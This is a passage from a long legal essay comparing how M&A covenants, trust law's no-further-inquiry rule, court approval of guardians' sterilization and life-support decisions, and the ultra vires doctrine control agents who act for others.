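A seller won in the same court five months later. In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), the private equity firm Kohlberg had agreed in March 2020 to buy DecoPac, which supplies cake decorations to supermarkets, for $550 million. Sales fell sharply as people stopped holding parties. DecoPac drew $15 million from its credit line and cut its labor costs, and Kohlberg argued that both steps broke the ordinary-course covenant.

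The court disagreed. DecoPac had used its credit line before, and it normally reduced labor when it had fewer orders to fill. DecoPac also told Kohlberg about the loan and repaid it. The court also found that the sales decline was not a material adverse effect, so it ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase.

DecoPac's contract also measured the ordinary course against past practice, so softer wording doesn't explain why its seller won. DecoPac did somewhat more of what it usually did in a slow month, whereas Strategic stopped doing much of what a luxury hotel does. The two cases suggest that the standard is fairly predictable at the extremes, but it would have been much harder to advise a hotel company that closed half its restaurants and kept its pools open.

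A list could have made that advice easier. If it had required consent before the company laid off more than 100 people or closed a hotel for more than a week, Strategic's managers would have known they had to ask. The drafters wrote detailed definitions that mentioned ashtrays and soap, but in 2019 they would have had to think mass layoffs at luxury hotels were worth listing.

### How common the wordings are

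Almost all American deals with a delayed closing contain an ordinary-course covenant: 98 percent in 2024–25, according to a table by the law firm Whiteford that draws on the American Bar Association's study of private-company acquisitions. Agreements differ more about consent. In 68 percent of those deals, the ordinary-course covenant expressly barred the buyer from unreasonably withholding consent, up from 60 percent in 2020–21. For negative covenants, the figure was 75 percent.

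Sellers have good reason to want this protection more often for the consent list, since a list is more likely to cover something harmless, like the carpenter's shares. A seller without it has a much weaker argument if the buyer refuses consent because it regrets the price.

These figures come from a fairly small sample of modest deals. Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA’s 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* reports that 97 of the deals had a delayed closing and that prices ranged from $25 million to $900 million, with most below $200 million. Multibillion-dollar acquisitions may have different terms.

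Flat covenants like the one that hurt Anbang became more common in Canada. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that 86 percent of ordinary-course covenants in a survey of Canadian private deals had no "efforts" qualifier, compared with 67 percent in the 2018 survey. The article suggests that the pandemic probably influenced the change. Sellers had reason to insist on softer wording after the pandemic, but buyers had also learned how much they could gain from the strict version.

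### When consent becomes control

A nervous buyer might want to approve every contract and price change before closing. The seller has good reason to resist, because the deal may fall through. If a family-owned furniture company spends four months waiting for permission to change its prices and the buyer then withdraws, the family is left with an unsold and weaker business.

Antitrust law also limits what the buyer can demand. In the United States, the parties to a large acquisition generally have to notify the government and wait before closing. The buyer may not take control of the other company during the wait, and if the two companies compete, they have to keep competing until the sale is complete. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping."

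Computer Associates, a software company, agreed to buy a competitor, Platinum Technology, in 1999. Under their agreement, Platinum needed Computer Associates' approval to offer customers discounts of more than 20 percent. The Justice Department sued, and the companies settled in 2002. The discount threshold gave Computer Associates a say over a competitor's prices while the two were still supposed to be competing for customers, even though it looked much like a threshold on borrowing.

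In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million to settle similar claims. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that XCL Resources and Verdun Oil had taken control of much of EP Energy's daily business before they were allowed to buy it, and that EP had stopped drilling new wells as a result.

A buyer can usually insist on approving the seller's large loans and new shares, which affect what the buyer will own after closing, but it should leave everyday prices and customers to the seller. A buyer that requires the seller to ask before spending $50 may be breaking the law. An owner can impose the same rule on an agent she appoints, and the main drawback is the time they both lose.

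Strict ordinary-course covenants make that boundary harder to respect in an emergency. If a hotel chain has agreed to sell itself to a rival and a hurricane closes half its hotels, it may have to ask the rival before it lays off staff or changes its services. The parties can reduce this problem at signing by letting the seller take reasonable emergency measures without consent, as long as it tells the buyer promptly.

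## Self-dealing by trustees and the no-further-inquiry rule

A seller who has agreed to sell his company needs the buyer's consent for unusual steps, partly because he may gain from decisions that hurt the buyer. A trustee who wants to buy the property he manages has a similar conflict. In a trust, the settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for one or more beneficiaries. A trustee with power to sell the trust's land normally chooses the buyer and agrees on the price. If he is the buyer, nobody can rely on that choice, so he needs someone else's permission.

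If a trustee buys trust property for himself without permission, a beneficiary can undo the sale, even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because once the beneficiary shows that the trustee bought for himself, the court doesn't consider whether the deal was good. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) explains that the rule covers even transactions that left the trust better off.

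### From a market lease to the Uniform Trust Code

*Trustee's Duty of Loyalty*, a survey of English and Canadian cases, begins with *Keech v. Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. Nobody accused him of fraud, and he seems to have taken nothing the child could have had, but the court made him hold the new lease for the child and hand over the profits. The court worried that other trustees might not try very hard to renew a child's lease if they could have it themselves when the landlord refused.

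Later judges worried more about proof. Lord Hardwicke observed in 1747 that a trustee who cheats is well placed to hide it. In 1803 Lord Eldon thought no court could find the truth in most such cases, "however honest the circumstances" of a particular one. English courts had settled the strict rule by the early nineteenth century. In *Davoue v. Fanning* (1816), Chancellor Kent of New York adopted it and let beneficiaries cancel a sale without showing that it had harmed them.

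The Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute from the drafters of the power-of-attorney act, puts the rule in section 802. Boxx (2006) explains in *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* that the Code keeps the strict version only for direct dealings between the trustee and the trust. If the trustee deals with someone close to him, such as his wife or brother, the court presumes that the conflict affected the transaction, but he can try to prove otherwise.

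Suppose a trustee sells trust land to his brother. Under the older case law, the beneficiary had to show that the sale substantially affected the trustee's own interests. She would probably succeed if the brothers ran a business together. If they hadn't spoken for ten years, the court might ask only whether the trustee had sold with ordinary care. Under the Code, she gets the presumption of a conflict of interest in both cases.

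The Code is less clear about how the trustee can rebut the presumption. Its text implies that he must show the conflict did not affect the sale, but under the official comments he must prove that the sale was in the beneficiaries' best interests. Boxx warns that the uniform law commissioners don't vote on the comments, so courts should treat them only as guides. She also thinks the best-interests test is harder to pass than a fairness test, because a sale at a fair price may still not be in the beneficiaries' best interests if they wanted to keep the land.

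### Permission and delay

A trustee can protect a purchase from challenge in several ways.

- The settlor can allow it in the terms of the trust.
- A court can approve it in advance, after considering whether it would be good for the beneficiaries.
- A beneficiary can consent beforehand or ratify the purchase later, if she knows the material facts. One beneficiary's consent does not normally bind the others.
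- A beneficiary can lose the right to object by waiting too long. Under the Code, she may have only a year to sue after the trustee sends her a report that adequately discloses the possible claim and tells her the deadline.

So the rule allows self-dealing if someone without the trustee's conflict approves it. The last item, however, requires no approval, but a trustee who doesn't disclose the self-dealing can't rely on the one-year limit.

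### A field that rises by a third

Suppose a trustee holds a field for two sisters. An appraiser values it at $300,000, and the trustee buys it himself at that price without asking anyone. Two years later it is worth $400,000.

Either sister can ask a court to cancel the sale. If it does, the trustee gets his $300,000 back and the trust gets back a field worth $400,000, so the trust is $100,000 better off than if the sale had stood. The court may also adjust for the rent he collected and the taxes he paid. If he has sold the field to an innocent buyer for $400,000, the court can order him to hand over his $100,000 profit.

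If the field had fallen to $200,000, the sisters would presumably have let the sale stand and kept his money in the trust. Only a beneficiary can cancel the sale, so the sisters have a free option, like a principal deciding whether to ratify. This gives the trustee a strong reason to get their consent first. If both sisters had agreed after he told them everything he knew, he could have kept the field and the extra $100,000.

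An appraisal is only an estimate, and another competent appraiser might have valued the field at $330,000. The trustee chose the appraiser and the date of the sale. He may also have heard about a planned road that would make the field more valuable, and the sisters would find it hard to prove that he had. The rule therefore applies even to a trustee who paid the full appraised value, though this seems unfair if he was honest.

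### How specific the trust's terms must be

A power to sell shouldn't by itself let a trustee sell to himself. Otherwise, the settlor would give up the protection against self-dealing almost every time she gave him a useful power. Adding "on whatever terms the trustee thinks best" doesn't change this, because it relies on the trustee's judgment just when he has a reason to misuse it. A careful settlor who wants her son, the trustee, to be able to buy the family farm should say so, and probably also say how to set the price.

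But courts don't always insist on such words. Langbein points out that settlors often waive the rule by implication, when they choose a trustee who already has a conflict. A man might leave his property in trust for his wife while she lives and then for their children, and name their daughter as trustee. Every dollar the daughter spends on her mother reduces what she and her siblings will receive. He knew that when he chose her, so he must have meant her to make those decisions anyway.

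That doesn't show that he meant her to buy her mother's house from the trust. She can't avoid the first conflict while she is trustee, but she creates the second by deciding to buy. A court that treats her appointment as permission for both goes well beyond what the father's choice implies.

Boxx collects cases in which some courts read a trust's terms very broadly. In *Helman v. Mendelson* (2001), a Maryland court found nothing improper in loans from a trust to its trustee because the trust contained an exoneration clause, which excuses a trustee from liability for certain mistakes. In *Tays v. Metler* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted a good-faith exception, relying on both the trustee's broad authority to invest and the fact that the settlor had intended the conflict of interest.

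*Helman* is the harder decision to defend. A settlor may want to keep her brother from losing his house over an honest mistake as trustee without meaning to let him borrow the trust's money. Baron (1998), in *Self-Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*, quotes the traditional reply that the strict rule removes the motive for fraud and protects people, such as children, who must entrust their property to others. Reading an exoneration clause as permission to self-deal would restore that motive.

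Boxx also cites decisions that went against the trustee, and she warns that the sample is small because nobody knows how trial courts decide cases that are never appealed. A trustee who relies on general wording therefore takes a real risk. Still, trust law is less strict about the wording needed to authorize self-dealing than the power-of-attorney act is about the wording needed to authorize gifts.

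### Langbein's case for a best-interest defense

Langbein, a law professor at Yale, would have courts presume that the purchase was invalid but let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving that the purchase was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The trustee who bought the field could keep it if he convinced the court, for instance, that the trust needed cash for a sister's medical bills, that he had advertised the field for six months, and that nobody had offered more than $280,000.

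Langbein's historical argument is powerful. Judges adopted the strict rule when the English Court of Chancery, which handled trusts, was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted before hearing the evidence, and nobody could cross-examine them in court. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, and he had many other duties. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law," after Dickens's novel about a long Chancery lawsuit. Modern courts can order a trustee to produce documents and answer questions in person. Trustees also keep much better records than they once did and have to tell beneficiaries more. Washington State, for example, requires advance written notice of important, unusual transactions, including certain sales of land.

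Langbein also thinks the strict rule rests on a misunderstanding of conflicts of interest. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it. The law could make patients go to a second dentist for the crown, which would prevent some unnecessary work, but everyone would have to pay for two examinations. So the law allows the conflict and punishes abuse. English law once made trustees work for nothing because their fees come out of the beneficiaries' property. American law allows reasonable fees because beneficiaries do better with a skilled trustee.

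His most striking example is the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, which lets a husband decide whether to end his unconscious wife's life support, although he may inherit whatever her treatment doesn't use up. The act relies on safeguards such as review by a judge if another relative objects. It is odd to trust him with that decision when a court would refuse to consider his reasons for buying a field from a trust he managed for her.

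The strict rule can also punish useful conduct. *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), one of the cases Langbein criticizes, concerned an Illinois farmer who rented land from a woman and became its trustee when she died. His lease ended about two weeks later, just before the new farming year, when good tenants were hard to find. He stayed for another year at a higher rent and hid nothing. The court still held that he had to give up his profit. A trustee who knew about that decision might leave the land empty, to nobody's benefit.

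Langbein's final argument rests on existing exceptions to the rule. Legislatures already let a bank trustee deposit trust cash with itself and invest trust money in its own funds. When a trustee asks a court to approve a purchase in advance, the judge considers whether it is in the beneficiaries' best interest. If judges can answer that question before a purchase, Langbein sees no good reason to stop them from answering it afterward. In a talk reported in Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019), he still called the rule "very harsh."

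### Leslie's defense of the strict rule

Melanie Leslie, a law professor at Cardozo, answered Langbein the same year with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, in the *William & Mary Law Review* (2005). They disagree largely about how well anyone can monitor a trustee. In *Trusting Trustees*, Leslie (2005) is less confident than Langbein that the settlor's lawyer will protect the beneficiaries. He thinks banks behave well partly because they want these lawyers to recommend them, but she fears the lawyers may want business from the banks and so have a reason not to complain.

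If beneficiaries can't easily see what a trustee is doing, better court procedures help them less than Langbein suggests. A court can question a trustee only after someone has become suspicious enough to sue. By then, the trustee will have written most of the records himself, and if he knew he might need a defense, he could have prepared those records before buying trust property.

Suppose a trustee pays $260,000 for a field worth $300,000, and the beneficiaries have a one-in-four chance of defeating his claim that the purchase was good for them. If losing means only that he returns the field and gets his money back, he has a three-in-four chance of keeping a $40,000 bargain, for an expected gain of $30,000. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, the beneficiaries need to prove only that he was the buyer, which the land records will usually show, although he could still buy in someone else's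 name. Courts could impose heavier penalties instead, but those would also fall on honest trustees who had lost their paperwork.

A supporter of the strict rule can also answer the argument from advance approval. A trustee who asks a judge beforehand doesn't know whether the field's value will rise or fall. He has to reveal his plan, and the sisters can object or find another buyer while the trust still owns the land. By the time of a later lawsuit, the other buyers may have gone, and the trustee has a strong incentive to remember the sale favorably. The judge may ask the same question either way but will have much better evidence when asked in advance. Even Langbein accepts that a trustee can easily avoid some conflicts, since he can invest in anything except the trust's own property.

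By 2006, according to Boxx, Leslie was defending the strict rule mainly for professional trustees. Their beneficiaries receive complicated statements and may not notice that a bank serving as trustee has bought something from a company it owns. Leslie would let amateur trustees defend a purchase made in good faith, since most have never heard of the rule and so can't be deterred by it. She objected that the Uniform Trust Code had nearly abolished the rule for banks, because banks mostly deal with the trust through related companies.

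Boxx doubts that amateurs are easier to watch. A brother who serves as trustee may not be on speaking terms with his sister, or may not know how to explain the accounts. She also thinks a cautious bank would fear having to rebut a presumption almost as much as it fears the strict rule. She suggests instead making professional trustees easier to replace, which would give them a reason to listen to beneficiaries.

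Leslie's side has the better argument when a trustee decides to buy land from the trust, because he can usually wait and ask. Langbein's argument is stronger for someone like the Illinois farmer, who did not create the conflict and had about two weeks to deal with it. It is also stronger when the beneficiaries are small children who can't consent and the property is worth less than a court application would cost.

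### Looser rules for family agents and company directors

The power-of-attorney act adopts something close to Langbein's view by tolerating conflicting interests. Under section 114(d), quoted in JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, a careful agent acting for the principal's best interest isn't liable "solely because the agent also benefits." Langbein had cited a 2004 draft of this provision as evidence that the law was moving toward his view.

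Suppose a daughter holds power of attorney for her mother, who no longer drives and needs money. The daughter buys her mother's car for $9,000, the price a dealer offered. Under section 114(d), the purchase alone doesn't make her liable. If she held the same car as trustee, a beneficiary could cancel the sale without showing that anything was wrong with it. The absent owner's friend would have less freedom than the daughter, because the act separately limits how agents who aren't relatives can benefit themselves.

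There are good reasons to relax the rule for relatives. Most people appoint a spouse or child who will probably inherit from them, so nearly every decision to save or spend involves a conflict. A strict rule would make it hard for a son to share a house with his mother and split the bills. But Langbein's argument for trustees depended heavily on good records and disclosure, and both are much weaker for agents. An agent under the act has to keep records, but generally has to show them only to people who are entitled to see them and ask. So the drafters relaxed the rule in a setting where, as Whitton warned, abuse is already hard to detect.

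Company directors were also subject to a strict rule at first. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) describes Delaware law before 1970 as faithful to Lord Eldon's idea that a fiduciary may use his power only for the purposes for which he accepted it. Corporate law has since moved toward regulating directors' conflicts instead of forbidding them.

Delaware's section 144, as amended in March 2025, protects a director's deal with his own company if it meets one of three conditions. Directors with no stake in the deal can approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, once they know the material facts. Shareholders with no stake can approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote. Otherwise, the deal has to be fair to the company and its shareholders. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors without one has to give the board's approval. A controlling shareholder who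 wants to buy out the others and take the company private needs approval from both such a committee and the shareholders with no stake, unless the deal is fair.

Suppose a director sells his company a warehouse for $5 million. If the other directors know about his interest and properly approve the price, a shareholder can't have the sale canceled just because she thinks the warehouse was worth $4.5 million. The Delaware rule is lenient toward the director, but like the trust rule, it gives him a strong reason to get someone else's approval. Section 114(d) gives the daughter no such reason, since she can buy the car without telling anyone.

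The sisters who own the field also have more reason to refuse a bad price than the other directors do, because they would lose their own money. The directors would mostly lose the shareholders' money, and they may have worked with the seller for years and hope to keep doing so. A shareholder who distrusts the directors can at least sell her shares if the company is publicly traded, but the beneficiary of a family trust often has one trustee and no easy way to leave.

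## Court approval for guardians' gravest decisions

The sisters who owned the field could refuse to let their trustee buy it, or agree if they liked the price. A person under guardianship often can't give legally valid consent, and she may not have chosen her guardian. Parents are normally their child's guardians from birth, and courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage for themselves.

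An express-grant rule is of little use to such a person. The absent owner could have written, "You may give my nephew $5,000," and an American who signs a power of attorney can grant any of the hot powers in the same way, but a woman who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth could never have done so. If only her own words could authorize a grave act, nobody could do it for her, even if she badly needed it. A judge therefore supplies the authority. In France, for example, a guardian generally needs a judge's permission for what the 2008 decree classes as acts of disposition.

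But a judge's order is an imperfect substitute for an express grant, which shows what the principal wants. The judge may have to decide what would be good for someone whose wishes nobody knows. Courts have disagreed sharply about whether they can do this safely when asked to authorize a sterilization, which usually can't be reversed.

### Washington's criteria

In the Supreme Court of Washington's *In Re Hayes* (1980), Sharon Hayes wanted to become the guardian of her daughter Edith and have her sterilized. Edith was 16 and functioned at the level of a four- or five-year-old. Her mother and doctors believed she was sexually active and likely to become pregnant, and they worried about the long-term effects of ordinary contraception.

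The trial judge dismissed the request because he thought he had no power to grant it. Edith's guardian ad litem, who represented her in the case, agreed that a court needed a specific statute. This was an express-grant argument about the court's own powers. Justice Rosellini accepted it in his dissent, quoting a summary of earlier cases in which judges had found sterilization "too awesome a power to be inferred from general statutory provisions."

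The majority held that the state constitution already gave the trial court enough power. But it would not let parents decide alone, because it could not presume their interests were the same as their child's. Edith's parents had looked after her well, but the search for safe contraception had left them depressed and exhausted, so they had understandable reasons of their own for wanting the operation.

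Under the majority's criteria, whoever asks for a sterilization has to prove several things by "clear, cogent and convincing" evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases:

- The person can't make the decision herself and is unlikely to become able to in the foreseeable future.
- She can physically have a child, is likely to have sex that could make her pregnant, and will never be able to care for a child, even with reasonable help.
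- Less drastic methods, including supervision and education, won't work, and the proposed operation is the least invasive one.
- Science is not about to produce a reversible operation, another less drastic method or an advance in treating her disability.

The ward must also have a guardian ad litem with no stake in the outcome. The judge must get independent advice based on a full medical, psychological and social evaluation, and must take the ward's own views into account as far as possible.

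The court found that Edith's mother had not proved enough to justify sterilization, because Edith had years of education ahead of her and nobody had shown that every other form of contraception would fail. It sent the case back for more evidence.

Justice Stafford accepted that courts had the power but would have waited for the legislature to set a policy. He also objected that the final criterion made the applicant prove a negative. His objection seems right, because a doctor can testify about which contraceptives Edith has tried but can hardly prove that no laboratory is close to a discovery.

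### Canada's refusal

Six years later, in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let judges authorize such operations at all. "Eve" was a 24-year-old woman with an intellectual disability and extreme expressive aphasia, which made it very hard for her to communicate. Even a psychiatrist could not be sure how much she understood. At a school for disabled adults, she had become close to a male student, and they had talked of marriage. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she herself would have to raise the child, so she asked for permission to have Eve sterilized. A trial judge refused, but the provincial appeal court ordered a hysterectomy.

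Justice La Forest, writing for a unanimous court, restored the refusal. He held that the court's power to protect people who can't protect themselves exists for their benefit, so he could not consider the burden on Eve's mother. He found the supposed benefits to Eve weak. Nobody had shown that childbirth would be more traumatic for her than for other women, and removing her uterus to spare her the inconvenience of menstruation was clearly excessive.

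La Forest's main reason was that nobody could correct a mistake. A later judge can change an order that placed a child with the wrong parent, but no order can undo a sterilization. La Forest also thought judges knew too little about mental illness and contraception to decide wisely. He concluded that a court could never safely find that a non-therapeutic sterilization was for the person's benefit. A court could still authorize treatment for a serious condition, even if the treatment left the person sterile.

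He left the legislature free to adopt a different policy, but he would not infer one from general words. The province's Mental Health Act would have needed much stronger language to let a guardian consent to such an operation. Canada therefore also has an express-grant requirement here, but the grant must come from the legislature. Until the legislature provides one, according to the Manitoba Law Reform Commission, no one can consent to the operation for a person who lacks the capacity to do so.

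Eve's mother had also asked the court to use "substituted judgment." Under this test, which New Jersey's highest court adopted in *In re Grady* (1981), the judge tries to make the choice the person would make if she were competent. La Forest called this a fiction, since Eve had never been able to make such a choice. He was right about Eve, but the test makes more sense for someone who was once competent, such as a man who suffered a brain injury at fifty and may have told his wife beforehand what he would want.

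An absolute ban still seems too strict. Because sterilization is permanent and a refused applicant can apply again in a year, courts have good reason to require strong evidence before approving it. But an unwanted pregnancy can't be undone either. The ban also makes the outcome depend on whether the operation counts as treatment. In an earlier British Columbia case, an appeal court had approved a hysterectomy for a severely disabled child with an apparent phobia of blood, a decision La Forest described as "at best dangerously close to the limits" of what the law allowed. After *Eve*, a family in a similar position has a strong reason to describe its problem as medical.

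### Marion's Case in Australia

The High Court of Australia took a middle position in *Secretary, Department of Health and Community Services v. J.W.B. and S.M.B.* (1992), usually called *Marion's Case*. Marion was 14 and had an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy. Her parents wanted surgeons to remove her uterus and ovaries, partly to prevent pregnancy and menstruation. The High Court held that parents could not authorize this themselves but a court could. It left the Family Court to decide whether the operation would be good for Marion.

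Four judges, writing jointly, gave the most careful of the three explanations of why sterilization is special. They pointed out that parents can consent to an appendectomy, which is also invasive and irreversible. Sterilization differs because there is a significant risk of deciding wrongly and the consequences of a wrong decision are particularly grave.

The judges gave three reasons for the risk. First, people often underestimate what someone with an intellectual disability can understand, and doctors may share this misconception. Second, sterilization has social and psychological effects that doctors may not be the best people to judge. Third, the parents may have legitimate interests that conflict with the child's. The judges also worried that parents who could consent to every procedure could, for example, have one child's healthy kidney given to another.

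The judges acknowledged that a court would not always add much. If the disability was plainly profound and permanent, several kinds of caregivers had considered the effects, and the parents had no conflicting interest, the court would ordinarily do what the parents wanted. Marion's parents had argued that they shouldn't need court approval in such "clear cases." The judges replied that nobody could write a rule to identify those cases in advance.

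This reply burdens families with good reasons. The judges acknowledged that most parents could not afford the proceedings, that delay would probably cause "painful inconvenience," and that adversarial hearings were often poorly suited to these decisions. They asked for legislation to create a better process. In *Re X*, a New Zealand judge had been more willing to trust agreement. He approved a hysterectomy for a 15-year-old with a mental age of three months, but thought that in obvious cases parents could consent without the expense and anxiety of going to court.

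### How well approval works

Few figures exist on how often courts refuse. The High Court listed four earlier Australian decisions, and in all four the sterilization could go ahead. In two of them the judge had held that parents didn't need a court's permission. Four cases are too few to show whether judges were approving too easily. Families with weak cases may also never have applied, or may have dropped the idea once they learned they would have to persuade a judge.

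A better reason for concern is that some judges heard little from the child. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission submissions P v P*, the Family Court appears to have heard seven sterilization cases and to have sought out and considered the child's views in only one. Some of these children may have been unable to express a view, but the High Court had warned against assuming this.

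In the case behind *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl after hearing only from her mother's side, so nobody gave him reasons to refuse. The girl, described in the language of the time as "somewhat retarded," believed she was having her appendix removed. She found out what had happened two years later, when she had married and couldn't become pregnant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge.

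Washington had tried to prevent this by requiring a guardian ad litem. But in a 1991 case, *In re Guardianship of K.M.*, the guardian ad litem appointed for a girl did little to oppose her parents' plan. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reports that this guardian advised against giving her a lawyer and waived several of her rights. The appeals court held that she was entitled to independent counsel.

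A requirement for court approval also protects nobody if the doctors don't know about it. Disability Rights Washington investigated a hospital that had sterilized a girl named Ashley without a court order. The doctors had relied on an opinion from her parents' lawyer that no order was necessary, which was wrong under Washington law. The hospital let the people who wanted the operation tell it whether they had authority, much the same mistake the lawyers made when they took John Harrison's word that he could settle Brenda Makins's claim.

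When Washington's courts considered a standard form for requesting sterilization, the ACLU feared that it could lead to more sterilizations. A simple form that explained when a guardian needs permission might have helped, but a form makes both good and bad applications easier. Its effect therefore depends mostly on how carefully judges examine what guardians write in it.

For less drastic decisions, a legislature can require notice instead of advance approval. Under Maine's version of the 2017 uniform guardianship act, as set out in FindLaw's *Special limitations on guardian's power*, a guardian who imposes certain restrictions must tell the adult immediately, both orally and in writing, and notify certain other people within seven days. The notice must describe the restriction, give the court's contact details and explain the right to object. Notice is much less burdensome than a hearing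 and suits restrictions that a judge can lift the following week, but it would be almost useless for surgery that had already happened.

### When doctors and family agree

Mr. Y, an active Englishman in his fifties, had a cardiac arrest in June 2017 that caused extensive brain damage. He never regained consciousness, and doctors kept him alive with food and water through a tube. By October, one specialist thought that even if he woke up he would be profoundly disabled, and another saw no prospect of improvement. His wife and children believed that he would not want to be kept alive. Everyone agreed that the doctors should stop the feeding, after which he would die within two or three weeks.

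English courts had encouraged applications in such cases since *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), which concerned a man left in a vegetative state by the Hillsborough stadium disaster. The judges in *Bland* wanted doctors to seek a court's guidance "for the time being," while medicine and the law adjusted to new ways of keeping people alive. The House of Lords, which decided *Bland*, had taken a similar approach to sterilizing adults in *In re F* (1990). Most of the judges in that case thought a court's involvement was not legally necessary but was highly desirable, partly because it would protect the doctors from later criticism.

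In the UK Supreme Court case *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018), the Official Solicitor, who acts in court for people who lack mental capacity, argued that doctors should always need a court's approval before withdrawing food and water from someone in Mr. Y's condition. He could then obtain independent medical reports and make any arguments the patient needed. The hospital authorities replied that neither the common law nor the European Convention on Human Rights required court approval in every case.

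All five judges agreed with the hospital authorities. The trial judge, O'Farrell, had held that no court application was needed if the doctors had followed the Mental Capacity Act and good medical practice, nobody interested in the patient's welfare disagreed, and there were no other doubts. The five judges' ruling also matters outside cases like Mr. Y's because, according to the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine's *LEPU Update 31 July 2018* (2018), it answered the wider question of when doctors must go to court before withholding or withdrawing any life-sustaining treatment.

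The British Medical Association had told the court that it was illogical to single out these patients. The UK Human Rights Blog's *No need for court order for withdrawal of nutrition* (2018) explains that doctors often withdraw treatment from people left unconscious by a severe stroke, usually without involving the courts. If a judge has to approve one kind of withdrawal, it's hard to see why the others should be exempt. But requiring approval for all of them would bring the cases of many dying patients to court.

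Mr. Y's case illustrates the problem of delay. The hospital trust applied on November 1, 2017, and O'Farrell ruled in its favor nine days later. But the doctors continued the feeding while the Official Solicitor appealed, and Mr. Y died of an infection on December 22. If his family was right about what he wanted, he spent the seven weeks between the application and his death receiving treatment he would have refused. His widow felt unable to take part in the appeal. This was a test case, and an ordinary application might involve no appeal. But a judge deciding what was best for the patient would need more evidence than O'Farrell did.

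The strongest evidence for the other side also came from Mr. Y's case. The Official Solicitor asked another specialist for a report, which he had to base on the medical records because Mr. Y had died. He thought doctors would have needed further assessments over a longer period to reliably conclude that Mr. Y was in a permanent vegetative state. Without the lawsuit, perhaps nobody would have asked him. Two doctors and a loving family can all agree because they rely on the same uncertain diagnosis.

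He did not say the diagnosis was wrong, however, and a different one might not have changed the decision. Mr. Y's family thought he would not want to live with the disabilities he was likely to have even if he woke up. But the report shows why O'Farrell's condition about "other doubts" is important, because a doctor who waits for a relative to object will miss a mistake that the relatives share.

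The Australian judges had thought it impossible to define the clear cases, while the English courts were willing to rely largely on agreement. The difference can be defended because Mr. Y had been competent for most of his life, so his family had some basis for saying what he would want. Marion's parents had no such evidence, and the people who agreed about her might all have underestimated her.

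Waiting also affected the two patients differently. Surgeons did not operate on Marion while a court considered her case, but doctors kept treating Mr. Y, who couldn't consent, while the courts considered his. Under *Bland*, doctors should stop treatment once it is no longer in the patient's best interests.

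## Ultra vires, the indoor management rule and the protection of outsiders

A supplier who wants to sell a company 200 chairs can't wait for a judge's approval, as a hospital can before it operates. He also can't easily find out what the company's directors are allowed to do. A fourth approach therefore holds the company to a deal that an outsider made in good faith, even if the directors exceeded the company's internal limits on their authority. The supplier still gets paid, and the shareholders can pursue the directors for the breach. British company law started from nearly the opposite position and took more than a century to reach this one.

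### A railway outside the company's objects

A Victorian company had to register a memorandum stating its "objects," the kinds of business it existed to carry on. The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company included making, selling and hiring out railway carriages. The company nevertheless agreed to finance a Belgian railway that Riche and his brother would build between Antwerp and Tournai. It later backed out, and Riche sued.

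In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v. Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contract was ultra vires (beyond the company's powers) and therefore void. Lord Cairns thought that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid. The lower court's judges had split evenly. One of them, Blackburn, had argued that a company could make any kind of contract unless Parliament clearly took that power away, and he found no sign that it had.

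The Lords' rule was stricter than the usual rule for agents. A competent principal can ratify a gift that the power of attorney didn't allow, but Ashbury's shareholders couldn't ratify the railway contract even unanimously, which is odd if the rule existed to protect them.

The usual justification was that anyone could look up a company's objects. Courts treated outsiders as knowing what was in the public register, whether or not they had read it. Lord Parker explained in a later case that a statement of objects was meant to show investors what the company would do with their money and to show outsiders how far its powers went. Narrower objects reduced investors' risk but gave outsiders less protection.

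The courts softened the rule in 1880 by letting companies do things reasonably incidental to their objects, but lenders were still at risk. In *Re Introductions* (1970), a company had borrowed money for pig breeding, which was not among its objects. Its objects did include borrowing, but the court held that it could borrow only to support its proper business. The lender couldn't enforce the loan because it knew what the money was for, and a lender that hadn't asked would probably have been better off.

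### Objects clauses that covered everything

Company lawyers responded by making the lists of objects longer. Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had a huge number of objects and a final clause that made each one independent of the others. The company underwrote an issue of shares in the Anglo-Cuban Oil Bitumen and Asphalt Company, which meant guaranteeing that someone would buy them. The House of Lords held in *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918) that Essequibo had the power to do this, even though it had little to do with rubber or tobacco, because the company's objects included dealing in shares. A judge in the court below had doubted that the public could understand such clauses.

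In *Bell Houses v. City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that let a property developer carry on any other business that its directors thought would go well with its main one. The developer was suing for a fee for introducing another company to a source of finance, and that company argued that the developer had no power to earn money that way. If the argument had succeeded, the ultra vires rule, which was meant to protect the developer's shareholders, would have cost them the fee.

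By then the list placed few real limits on directors. It also gave investors almost no information about where their money would go, since a rubber company's list could let it deal in shares, run ships and do anything else its directors liked. The remaining risk fell mostly on people who dealt with companies whose lawyers had left something out of the list.

### Limits that bind insiders

In 1945 a government committee proposed that a company should have the same powers as a person in its dealings with outsiders, and that its objects should operate only as a contract between the company and its shareholders. Parliament gave outsiders some protection when Britain joined the European Communities in the early 1970s, and more in 1989.

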